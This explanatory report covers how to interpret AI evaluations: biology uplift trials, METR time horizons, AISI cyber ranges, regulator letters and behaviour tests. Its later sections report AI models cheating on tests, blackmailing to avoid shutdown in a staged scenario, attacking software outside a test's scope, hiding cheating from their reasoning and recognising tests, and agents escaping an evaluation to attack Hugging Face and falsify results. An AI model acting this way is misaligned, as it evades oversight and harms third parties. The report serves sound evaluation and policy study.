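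Other results also lean towards AI giving modest help. In the cell culture task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. It became significant when Hong and colleagues counted only the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions. But they tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, and leaving out people who drop out can undo the balance that random assignment created, so this result is weaker evidence than its significance suggests. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but these amount to far fewer than 21 separate pieces of evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones.

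### Why the models did not help more

Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by watching and doing.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the trial participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. One task required participants to choose the right materials from a list, a step that needs a computer but no manual skill. Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 people in the AI group as requesting the correct materials, but many of them had also requested incorrect ones and then used those. Rodriguez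 and colleagues concluded that only 29 people had used both suitable materials and a suitable method. Twelve of those 29 succeeded (41%), whereas 12 out of 56 would be 21%.

Bad advice therefore probably accounts for some of the failures that seemed to be caused by clumsiness. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models made consequential mistakes that 2026 models do not, and they expect that later trials could find more uplift. Their figures cover only the AI group, so they help explain the result but do not change the comparison between the groups. It is still a prediction that better advice would help more people finish all three tasks.

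### Trials on paper and at the computer

AI helps novices much more when the task is done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours, and found substantial uplift. On a virology troubleshooting test, novices with AI scored 28%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Leading experts had averaged 22%. The latest models scored 55% to 61% without a human, so the novices evidently missed much of the help the models could have given them.

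Developers' own trials also mostly test planning. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed such a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either basic internet resources or the internet plus a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), after these trials and other tests Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave dangerous help, so it released the model under stricter safeguards as a precaution.

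Anthropic later ran trials in virology, and its system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview each list one. In the Mythos Preview trial, average scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 with the strongest form of AI help, according to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the card. Participants who used Mythos Preview still made an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those who used Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model.

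These numbers do not contradict the laboratory trial, because they measure the quality of written protocols rather than success in the laboratory. A grader can give a mostly correct protocol 0.68, but one critical failure in a laboratory may ruin the work. The developer also designs its own trial, chooses the participants and publishes the result. But developers can test a model close to its release, while Hong and colleagues published six months after their trial ended.

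By June 2026, Anthropic had judged that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel weapons, though it called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Both judgments concern people with more skill and money than the novices in Massachusetts.

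### What the laboratory trial leaves out

The trial of novices provides little evidence about trained biologists. The same model might help experts more, because they can recognise wrong answers and ask better questions, or less, because they already know how to do most of the work. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), notes that the trial directly addressed only one threat, novices doing laboratory work they could not otherwise do. Trials with teams of experts would be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define.

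Because the trial used harmless stand-in tasks, its success rates may be too high or too low for a real attacker. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project, and Hong and colleagues did not measure whether AI helps with these steps. A real attacker would have to do all of them, which could make success less likely. But an attacker could also work for longer than eight weeks, practise at home and ask other people for help, none of which the trial allowed.

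The participants may also have used AI poorly. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. Heavier users did not do significantly better in the cell culture task, which suggests that more use alone would not have solved the problem. This result does not show what people with better training in AI could have achieved.

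Finally, the models used in the trial are out of date. By METR's count, four new frontier models appeared while the trial was running. In June 2026, SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its biological filters off, and the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the model as highly capable on all of SecureBio's biology benchmarks. The laboratory trial cannot show how much that ability would help a novice.

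### What critics make of the evidence

Some biologists think tests of biological risk are a poor measure of real danger. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that releasing a deadly agent takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. On this view, evaluators mostly measure knowledge rather than the practical skill that attackers mainly lack.

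The laboratory trial supports this criticism. The models had outscored experts on biology benchmarks. Before the trial's results came out, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core sequence, and both predictions were too high. According to METR's account, several people then lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat. An official who had inferred danger directly from benchmark scores would have good reason to do the same.

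Other critics object to treating the null result as reassuring. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute part of it to errors that newer models no longer make. METR adds that trials may underestimate what people will eventually do with a model, because learning to use it well and building tools around it can take months. The METR author still considers the trial very informative, partly because nobody had known how well novices would do without AI.

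Both criticisms can be right. The first gives strong grounds to doubt that a high score on a written test makes a model dangerous in a novice's hands. It offers much less reassurance about the models of late 2026, because nobody in the trial used one.

### Three pieces of advice from one trial

An adviser whose only evidence was this trial could defend the sentences in the middle column below, but not those on the right, which are tempting because they are shorter.

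| Reader | What the trial supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Executive | "Novices with mid-2025 models did no better on the core tasks, but the trial could have missed a doubling and did not include our new model, so it is no reason to remove our biology safeguards." | "AI gives no uplift." |
| Regulator | "The effect on novices is uncertain and probably not huge for mid-2025 models, so we should commission a larger trial with current ones." | "AI raises the risk by 40%." |
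| Lawyer | "The trial neither shows that a model helped a particular person nor rules it out." | "A randomised trial proves that our client's model could not have contributed." |

The executive's claim presents a failure to detect uplift as proof that there was none, and applies a result about old models to a new one. Before relaxing anything, the company would need evidence about the new model with the safeguards customers will get.

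A regulator who said "AI raises the risk by 40%" would be claiming more than this trial showed. The figure comes from the estimate of 1.42 but leaves out the interval, which runs from a 26% reduction in success to a 162% increase. The estimate is also for success at a typical laboratory task, whereas the risk of an attack depends on how many people want to carry one out and on everything else they would have to do.

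A larger trial is a realistic request. By the standard formula, it would need roughly 440 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds from 6.6%, the same chance Hong and colleagues had aimed for. The original trial cost $1.9 million, and METR's author considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. He proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker benchmark tests that developers use for each release. This works only if the developer can tighten safeguards after release, which it cannot do for copies of a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

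These trials compare groups, which makes their results hard to apply to a lawsuit about one person. Even if the average effect is precisely measured as zero, AI could have helped some people and misled others. To argue that a model made the difference in a particular case, a lawyer would need evidence such as the person's conversations with the model, what they already knew and whether the model's advice was correct.

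## Tests of autonomous work and hacking

In the laboratory trial, novices did the work with a model's advice, but other evaluations leave the whole task to the model. Evaluators often report the result as a length of time, such as "four hours", or as a count of completed attempts, such as "three out of ten". These figures are easy to quote, and officials and executives often leave out the conditions under which they hold.

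### How METR builds a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. METR researchers introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. If there are no usable times, a researcher estimates how long the task would take. In early 2026 the suite had about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, and software could mark all of them.

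The model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%, which equals *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

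A model's horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. In the same runs on METR's older task suite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These figures imply a *β* of about 0.58, a shallow curve on which the model would complete about 72% of one-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks. An executive who hears only the 50% figure may plan to hand over a morning's work without the checking that the 80% figure would probably prompt.

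METR (2026) notes that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, so even an 80% horizon is too lenient for it. Measuring a 99% horizon would take roughly 300 very varied tasks in each range of task lengths, far more than METR has.

A model can succeed consistently on some tasks near its 50% horizon and fail consistently on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A company that found out which of its own tasks the model always completes could rely on it for those.

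### How precise the figure is

The 95% interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The METR researcher who co-wrote the original paper and wrote the list of limitations had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

In March 2026, METR (2026) tested how much the figures depend on choices in the analysis. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on all the tasks but 7 hours 11 minutes on the private ones alone, mainly because it did very well on a handful of public tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks.

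Altering the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes lowered its horizon from 12 hours to 9, although the altered record was strictly better than the real one. In the real data, a few failures on trivial tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so the predicted success rate stays above 50% for longer tasks, where METR has little data to constrain the curve. METR also calculates that only 80% of its researchers' estimates of task length are within a factor of four of the true length. It still considers the selection of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these choices.

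Such errors matter much less for the long-run trend, because horizons have grown from seconds to hours since 2019. An adviser can use the chart to argue that models are improving quickly at software tasks, but it is a poor basis for choosing one model over another whose horizon is 20% shorter.

### How to score a model that cheats

METR (2026) reported in June that it had caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits faults in the test or uses methods the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR could score such attempts in three ways, with very different results.

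| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval | What an adviser might infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model is level with Opus 4.6, so existing precautions may be enough. |
| Discard | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The model may be far ahead of its rivals, so the company should wait for better evidence. |
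| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given | The model can do weeks of skilled work, so the company needs much stricter precautions. |

The largest of the three figures is nearly seven working weeks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement. No task in its suite takes longer than 30 hours, and it treats all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

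The best way to score cheating depends on the decision the score will inform. A company that wants working software should count cheating as failure, because it would not get what it paid for. For an official who wants to know what the model can do, every option has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure can understate the model's ability, since a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it never did. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might get different figures.

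METR nevertheless judged that Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research, could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgement is plausible, but the trend is weak evidence on whether a particular model has departed from it. An adviser who writes that "METR's test showed the model was below the threshold" would be attributing to the test a conclusion that came from other evidence.

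OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the report. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, and that both sides understood the review to be about confidential information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Advice can be clear even when the interval is wide. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, it estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR did not need a precise figure to judge the model a low-risk, incremental improvement, because even the top of the range was below six hours. With Sol, the choice of scoring rule alone could make the model look ordinary or alarming.

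### How people misread time horizons

Sydney Von Arx of METR said people are "reading too much into the graph", as the writer Derek Thompson noted in his account of the misunderstandings. One common mistake is to think that a four-hour horizon means a model can work alone for four hours. METR explains that the hours measure how hard a task is for people, and that models usually finish much faster.

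The professionals in METR's comparison start without background knowledge of the project, much as a new employee or freelancer would, so somebody who knows it well might finish a "two-hour" task in far less time. The tasks are also mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires a model to use a computer by looking at the screen.

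According to METR, a company cannot delegate every task shorter than the horizon to a model, though executives may be most tempted to conclude that it can. METR adds that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work a company can automate. The model may need help half as often but fail in more complicated ways, which take people longer to fix.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* goes further, noting that no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the "messier" half of METR's original tasks, the half most like real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* also goes further, comparing forecasts based on the chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He found that OpenAI's own horizon on real work, measured at an 80% success rate, grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. This finding counts more against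 the forecasts than against METR's measurements, which cover tidy tasks with answers that software can check.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of the November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026) mentions the weakness in judgement in the headline of *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, but not the success rate, without which "a week" has no definite meaning.

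British ministers simplified a similar measure, AISI's horizon, which is the length of cyber task that a model completes 80% of the time within a fixed computing budget. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it estimated in February 2026 that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November 2025 estimate of every 8 months. The tasks cover only some of the skills an attacker needs, and only six tasks take eight hours or more.

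*AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), an open letter to business leaders published in April, stated that AISI had assessed that "frontier model capabilities are doubling every 4 months". The earlier estimate covered the length of certain tasks, but the letter applied it to capabilities in general. The letter also shortened the doubling time from 4.7 months to 4, which implies eightfold growth in a year instead of roughly sixfold. The ministers may have seen a newer estimate that included Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had beaten the earlier trend. But in May, AISI still considered it unclear whether that marked a new trend.

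The line then reached executives without its conditions. IT Security Guru (2026) reported that Muhammad Yahya Patel, an adviser at the security company Huntress, called it the detail that "should stop every leader in their tracks". AISI did not measure the damage attacks do, and it stated that its evidence does not show how these abilities translate to defended, real-world systems. Without those conditions, a board could easily take the line to mean that attacks will do twice as much damage every four months. The line also understates the models' abilities in one respect, because AISI's computing limit makes them look weaker than they are.

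### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, because shorter challenges test skills only in isolation. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish it. The model begins with access to the network.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

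Mythos Preview's success rate doubled in a month, but this is weak evidence that the model improved. If the two versions were equally able, a gap of at least three successes would appear by chance in about 37% of such comparisons, by Fisher's exact test. Results on AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, are better evidence of improvement. The newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version never completed it.

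Both ranges lacked protections that many companies have. Nobody was defending the networks, they had little of the usual defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. In a defended company, security staff might notice an intruder early and end the attack by cutting off its access. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable networks once it had access, but AISI could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

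Some readers took this uncertainty as reassurance. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reported that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks", but AISI had not tested it on such networks. Tom Quinn, writing for the news site Digit, correctly reported that AISI could not determine whether the model was capable of these attacks. The model's failure on the Cooling Tower range in April could be misread in the same way. AISI had designed that range to test attacks on industrial equipment, but the model got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that came first, so its failure revealed little about its ability to attack the equipment.

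AISI promised harder ranges with active defences, but its later Zero Energy range still had no security team.

### What authorities told firms

The open letter of 15 April asked business leaders to discuss cyber risk at board level, obtain Cyber Essentials (a government-backed certificate of basic security) and follow the advice of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Six days later, in a letter titled *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026), the communications regulator Ofcom told operators of essential services to assess the risks from frontier models and take appropriate action under their existing security duties.

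The two letters describe AISI's finding differently. Ministers called Mythos Preview "substantially more capable" at cyber offence than earlier models, while Black called it "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities and, in the next sentence, a "clear escalation". AISI had reported continued improvement on short challenges and significant improvement on long attacks, so each description fits part of the results, though someone who received only one of the letters would not have known that.

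On 15 May the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Treasury issued a joint statement to financial firms. In the version the FCA published, they ask boards to understand the risks. They ask firms to fix vulnerabilities faster and on a larger scale, manage weaknesses in their suppliers' software, recover quickly from attacks, and consider automated and AI-enabled defences.

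The authorities justified this by writing that the cyber capabilities of current models are "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve". They cited no test for this, and AISI's published results do not establish it. In the range, AISI compared models with an estimate of how long a person would need, which assumes a skilled person can finish. It did not report how often people succeed. The results support the claim that a model can do some expert work much faster, and the authorities may have had other evidence that models exceed what skilled people can achieve. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, softened the claim for its clients, writing that models "may already exceed" skilled people in speed, scale and cost.

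Some summaries also overstated the statement's legal force. The authorities said in a footnote that they did not intend to introduce new expectations. Yet RegTech Analyst's headline was *Bank, FCA and Treasury set out AI resilience rules*, and the summary at the top of RegAlert's *The Bank, FCA and HM Treasury joint statement on Frontier AI models* (2026) says the authorities "require" firms to act. Baker McKenzie was more careful, finding no new requirements but a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to apply existing rules. A bank's lawyer could therefore advise that the statement created no new duty, but warn that a bank that ignored it might struggle to defend its controls under the existing rules.

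Cyber agencies gave mostly familiar advice. NCSC New Zealand considers effective security controls the best defence and suggests that senior leaders ask whether their process for managing vulnerabilities needs to change. Richard Horne, head of the British NCSC, warned that AI would make vulnerabilities easier and cheaper to find and exploit, according to Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*. He added that the long-term effect could be positive if suppliers use the same tools. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) advised that the risk lies somewhere between the opposing positions in the public debate.

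### One piece of advice and its source

The letters' recommendation to obtain Cyber Essentials can be traced back to AISI's test, which showed that Mythos Preview could exploit poorly secured systems. From this, AISI drew the modest lesson that organisations should install updates, control access, configure their systems securely and keep logs. It pointed them to Cyber Essentials for help.

Kendall and Jarvis kept that advice and acknowledged that these were the same measures the government recommends against traditional threats. They added board discussions, insurance, supplier checks and the NCSC's free warning service. They also added the claim that capabilities are doubling every four months, which makes the advice more urgent but doesn't change what a firm should do.

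The ministers' letter does not mention that the simulated network had no defenders, that the model started inside it, or that AISI could not tell how the model would fare against a well-defended system. Black's letter omits these points too, though it links to AISI's evaluation. Her advice was also firmer. AISI had highlighted the importance of basic security and ministers had asked businesses to improve it, but Black wrote that Ofcom expected operators to take measures in line with the NCSC's more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework.

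The omissions matter little for a small company with old software and no security staff, because its network resembles the one in the test. They matter more for a large bank that already has the certificate and a team watching its network. To decide whether to spend several million pounds more on defence, its board needs to know how models perform against defended networks, which AISI's April test did not measure.

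## Tests of model behaviour and investigations of incidents

The hacking tests do not show what a company's AI agent will do when nobody has asked it to attack. Evaluators study this by staging situations in which a model could misbehave and counting how often it does, while investigators reconstruct real incidents. Evaluators can repeat a staged test and change one detail at a time, which investigators usually cannot do with an incident, but the model may behave differently in real use.

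### One result, two readings

Many results about behaviour have the form "the model does x under conditions y". Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay from the time of OpenAI's o1 model, calls this a "rabbit-duck problem", after the drawing that can be seen as either animal. Readers who already worried about x take the result as confirmation, while those who did not point to y and reply that somebody set the model up to misbehave. Leicht thinks both readings are often too simple. A model may be able to do x only because it has become more capable in general, which need not be alarming. But people also give models strange instructions in ordinary use, and nobody should want to release a model that a single bad prompt could lead into serious misconduct.

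In a test in May 2025, Anthropic researchers gave models access to the emails of a fictional user who planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless the user cancelled the shutdown. Headlines announced that an AI system resorts to blackmail, and the result was mentioned in Congress. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, most of the coverage failed to stress that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had tried repeatedly. When a model found a harmless option, such as emailing the chief executive, they added a line to the prompt to rule it out. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, cited the study as an example of how easily researchers can steer a model towards a result that makes headlines. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, defended the approach as a way to educate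 people about the risks.

The two sides mostly agreed on the facts. The test showed that a model could choose blackmail, but it did not estimate how often a model would do so in an office where it had other options.

In July 2025, an AISI report criticised many such tests for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses and control conditions. A control condition is the same situation with one feature changed. In the blackmail test, for example, evaluators could make the chief executive reachable in half of the runs. If the model stopped blackmailing in those runs, companies would have a practical reason to give their agents somebody to contact. If it blackmailed as often as before, critics could no longer attribute the blackmail to the model having nobody to contact.

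Leicht expects the divergent readings to make it hard to agree on thresholds. If a rule barred models from the internet once they "scheme", safety advocates would apply it as soon as an evaluator elicited scheming, while opponents would dismiss the same test as a toy example. He recommends that evaluators give more prominence to what models tend to do, since critics can less easily object that somebody asked for the misbehaviour. He also notes that a 1% rate of misbehaviour makes almost as good a headline as a 50% rate, although the two would justify very different precautions.

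### An attack that nobody requested

In September 2026, AISI published a result of roughly the kind Leicht recommends. It had put a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra through a security test in a simulation, with the model's cyber filters off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (an attack on software that other people's systems depend on) against software outside the scope of the test. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

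AISI also rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, and Astra still occasionally completed attacks. The 29.2% figure appears to come from runs with the original instructions. If so, the headline's "despite being told not to" fits the occasional attacks under the rewritten instructions better than it fits the 29.2%.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, including when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A company can act on this finding, however it interprets the percentages, by sending such requests to a person and blocking the action until that person answers.

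The percentages are consistent with 14 of 48 runs for Astra and 3 of 48 for Sol. If those were the counts, the 95% intervals would be about 17% to 44% for Astra and 1% to 17% for Sol, and a gap this large would appear by chance in fewer than 1% of comparisons between models equally prone to the behaviour. As with any test score, the intervals would apply only to this simulation.

OpenAI's own test ranked Astra and Sol the other way round. When OpenAI gave the models difficult or impossible tasks, without the safeguards used in its products, Sol went beyond the permitted targets in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. In its system card for Astra, OpenAI also reports a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

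Both rankings can be correct. OpenAI designed its test around what it had learned from a real intrusion in July, and a developer that has studied one kind of failure may fix it without fixing others. AISI noted that information from past incidents helps evaluators find related failures, but that finding new kinds remains an open problem. Ability may also explain part of the gap AISI found, because completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, and Sol may have attempted more attacks than it finished. But AISI also found that Astra carried out more unsanctioned attack activity overall, so ability is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

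An adviser who had seen only one of these tests could confidently tell a client that Astra is the safer model or the more dangerous one, depending on which test it was. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of a test. The defensible advice is specific to each setting: Astra stayed within its permitted targets on OpenAI's hard tasks but attacked targets outside them in AISI's simulation.

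### Results with and without safeguards

Customers get Astra with its filters on. AISI's result shows that training has not removed the tendency to attack from the underlying model, so customers are relying on the filters and on any limits they impose themselves. The result does not show how often the product will attack, because it does not include the share of attacks that the filters stop. A rate of 29.2% would fall to about 2.9% if the filters stopped 90% of attacks, and to about 0.3% if they stopped 99%. A customer's tasks may also give the model less occasion to attack than AISI's security test did.

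AISI noted that OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour. It added that companies may also need to isolate and monitor the model, and that both precautions could become less reliable as models improve.

Cyber filters offer little protection against misconduct that does not look like hacking. Suppose the bank in the earlier examples lets a filtered agent refund fees of up to £50, and the agent decides by itself to refund £500. The payment looks like any other, so a filter for cyberattacks is unlikely to stop it. AISI did not test anything like this, but its result is a reason for the bank to do so before letting the agent make payments.

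Testing only the filtered version has the opposite weakness. If the filtered Astra completed no attacks, a reader could not tell whether the model had stopped attempting them or the filters had caught every attempt. The difference matters if the filters fail or the developer relaxes them for trusted customers.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* calls on developers to report results from before and after they add safeguards. Its analysis of disclosures by leading developers found that they rarely evaluate both versions, do not use standard methods and often report results too vaguely to inform policy. It recommends requiring developers to disclose both sets of results to approved government bodies and to meet minimum standards for what they tell the public. A regulator could then see how much of a product's safety depends on its safeguards, and the developer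 would not have to publish everything the model can do without them.

For a deployer, the rates with and without filters are more useful together than either is alone. If the filters cut the rate from 30% to 1%, the product is fairly safe in the tested setting while they work. If they cut it from 2% to 1%, the risk in normal use is the same, but the risk if the filters fail is much lower.

### When a model recognises the test

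Models can sometimes work out that they are in a test. In April 2026, AISI described placing an open-source agent in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. AISI regards recognition of the simulation as the main limitation of its Astra result, and OpenAI acknowledges a similar limitation of its own tests in its system card.

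Recognition weakens a reassuring result because the model may behave well only when it thinks somebody is checking. In the simplest case, it behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and otherwise acts as it would in real use:

rate in the test = rate in real use × (1 − share of runs recognised as a test)

If a model misbehaves in none of 50 runs, the rate of misbehaviour in the test is probably below about 6%, by the formula for zero successes. But if the model recognised nine in ten of those runs as tests, its rate in real use could be as high as 58%. An evaluator usually does not know what share of runs the model recognised, and repeating the same test would not reveal it.

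Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that believes it is in a simulation may attack because it thinks nobody will be harmed, so Astra's 29.2% could overstate what it would do to real software. This offers limited reassurance, because a model can mistake a real system for a simulation. Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, when a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. This exposed real organisations to whatever Claude was willing to do in a simulation.

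Asking a model what it did, or reading its reasoning, is only a partial check on its behaviour. In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating in cyber evaluations had attempted it. Asking the models did not reliably reveal the attempts, and their chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works) often did not mention them. A transcript without suspicious reasoning therefore does not prove that the model behaved well.

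### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed a break-in by autonomous AI agents. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own and had broken out of an internal hacking evaluation. OpenAI then let outsiders examine what the agents had done.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra worked for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited chains of thought, its staff answered questions, and METR and Redwood took no payment. OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the report.

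The investigators used the transcripts to establish much of what happened between 7 and 13 July. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on their hacking tasks. They found a general way to cheat within hours, but wrongly judged that the automatic scorer might fail them for it, and spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate. This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, which 700 agents joined. More than 7% of the transcripts contained results that agents had deliberately falsified. The falsifications the investigators saw were easy to notice, and in the transcripts they had, they found no successful alteration of the original records.

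The investigators could only infer why the agents acted. The most common reason the agents gave in their chains of thought for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. The investigation found that some agents also wanted solutions to the benchmark, which an earlier report in The Decoder, based on OpenAI's first account, had given as the reason for the break-in. Greenblatt also reports that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". Both findings depend on written reasoning, which AISI had found to be incomplete in its own tests. A lawyer can say what reasons the agents recorded, but should be careful about calling those reasons their intentions.

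The investigators could not run experiments that might have tested their inferences, because they could not query the unreleased internal model responsible for most of the activity. Sol accounted for roughly 5%. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the investigators could not directly access data on the infrastructure, and that they had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Most of this analysis used Sol, which had taken part in the incident. In one case, an agent described a deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive.

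OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on a narrow scope that excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion went and whether OpenAI's planned repairs were adequate. A customer therefore cannot use the investigation to find out whether OpenAI has fixed the problem. Almost all the data also came from the one week, although OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise its own infrastructure after 13 July.

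### From one case to a rate

One well-documented incident proves that something can happen. Since July 2026, it has been clear that AI agents can coordinate an attack on another company without being instructed to. Such proof may be enough for an adviser to recommend a precaution when the harm would be severe and the precaution is easy to take, such as cutting off an agent's internet access when its task does not require it.

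The incident does not show how often such things happen. To calculate a rate, an investigator needs the number of comparable runs, including those in which nothing went wrong. All 1,200 agents in the incident were using the message board, so the 700 who joined (58%) do not give a rate for agents in general. The agents were also influencing each other, so their 700 decisions to join provide far less information than 700 independent runs. Evaluators could stage tests with groups of agents, but Anka Reuel, an evaluation researcher at Stanford, told NPR that testing many agents instead of one model adds sources of variation to the results.

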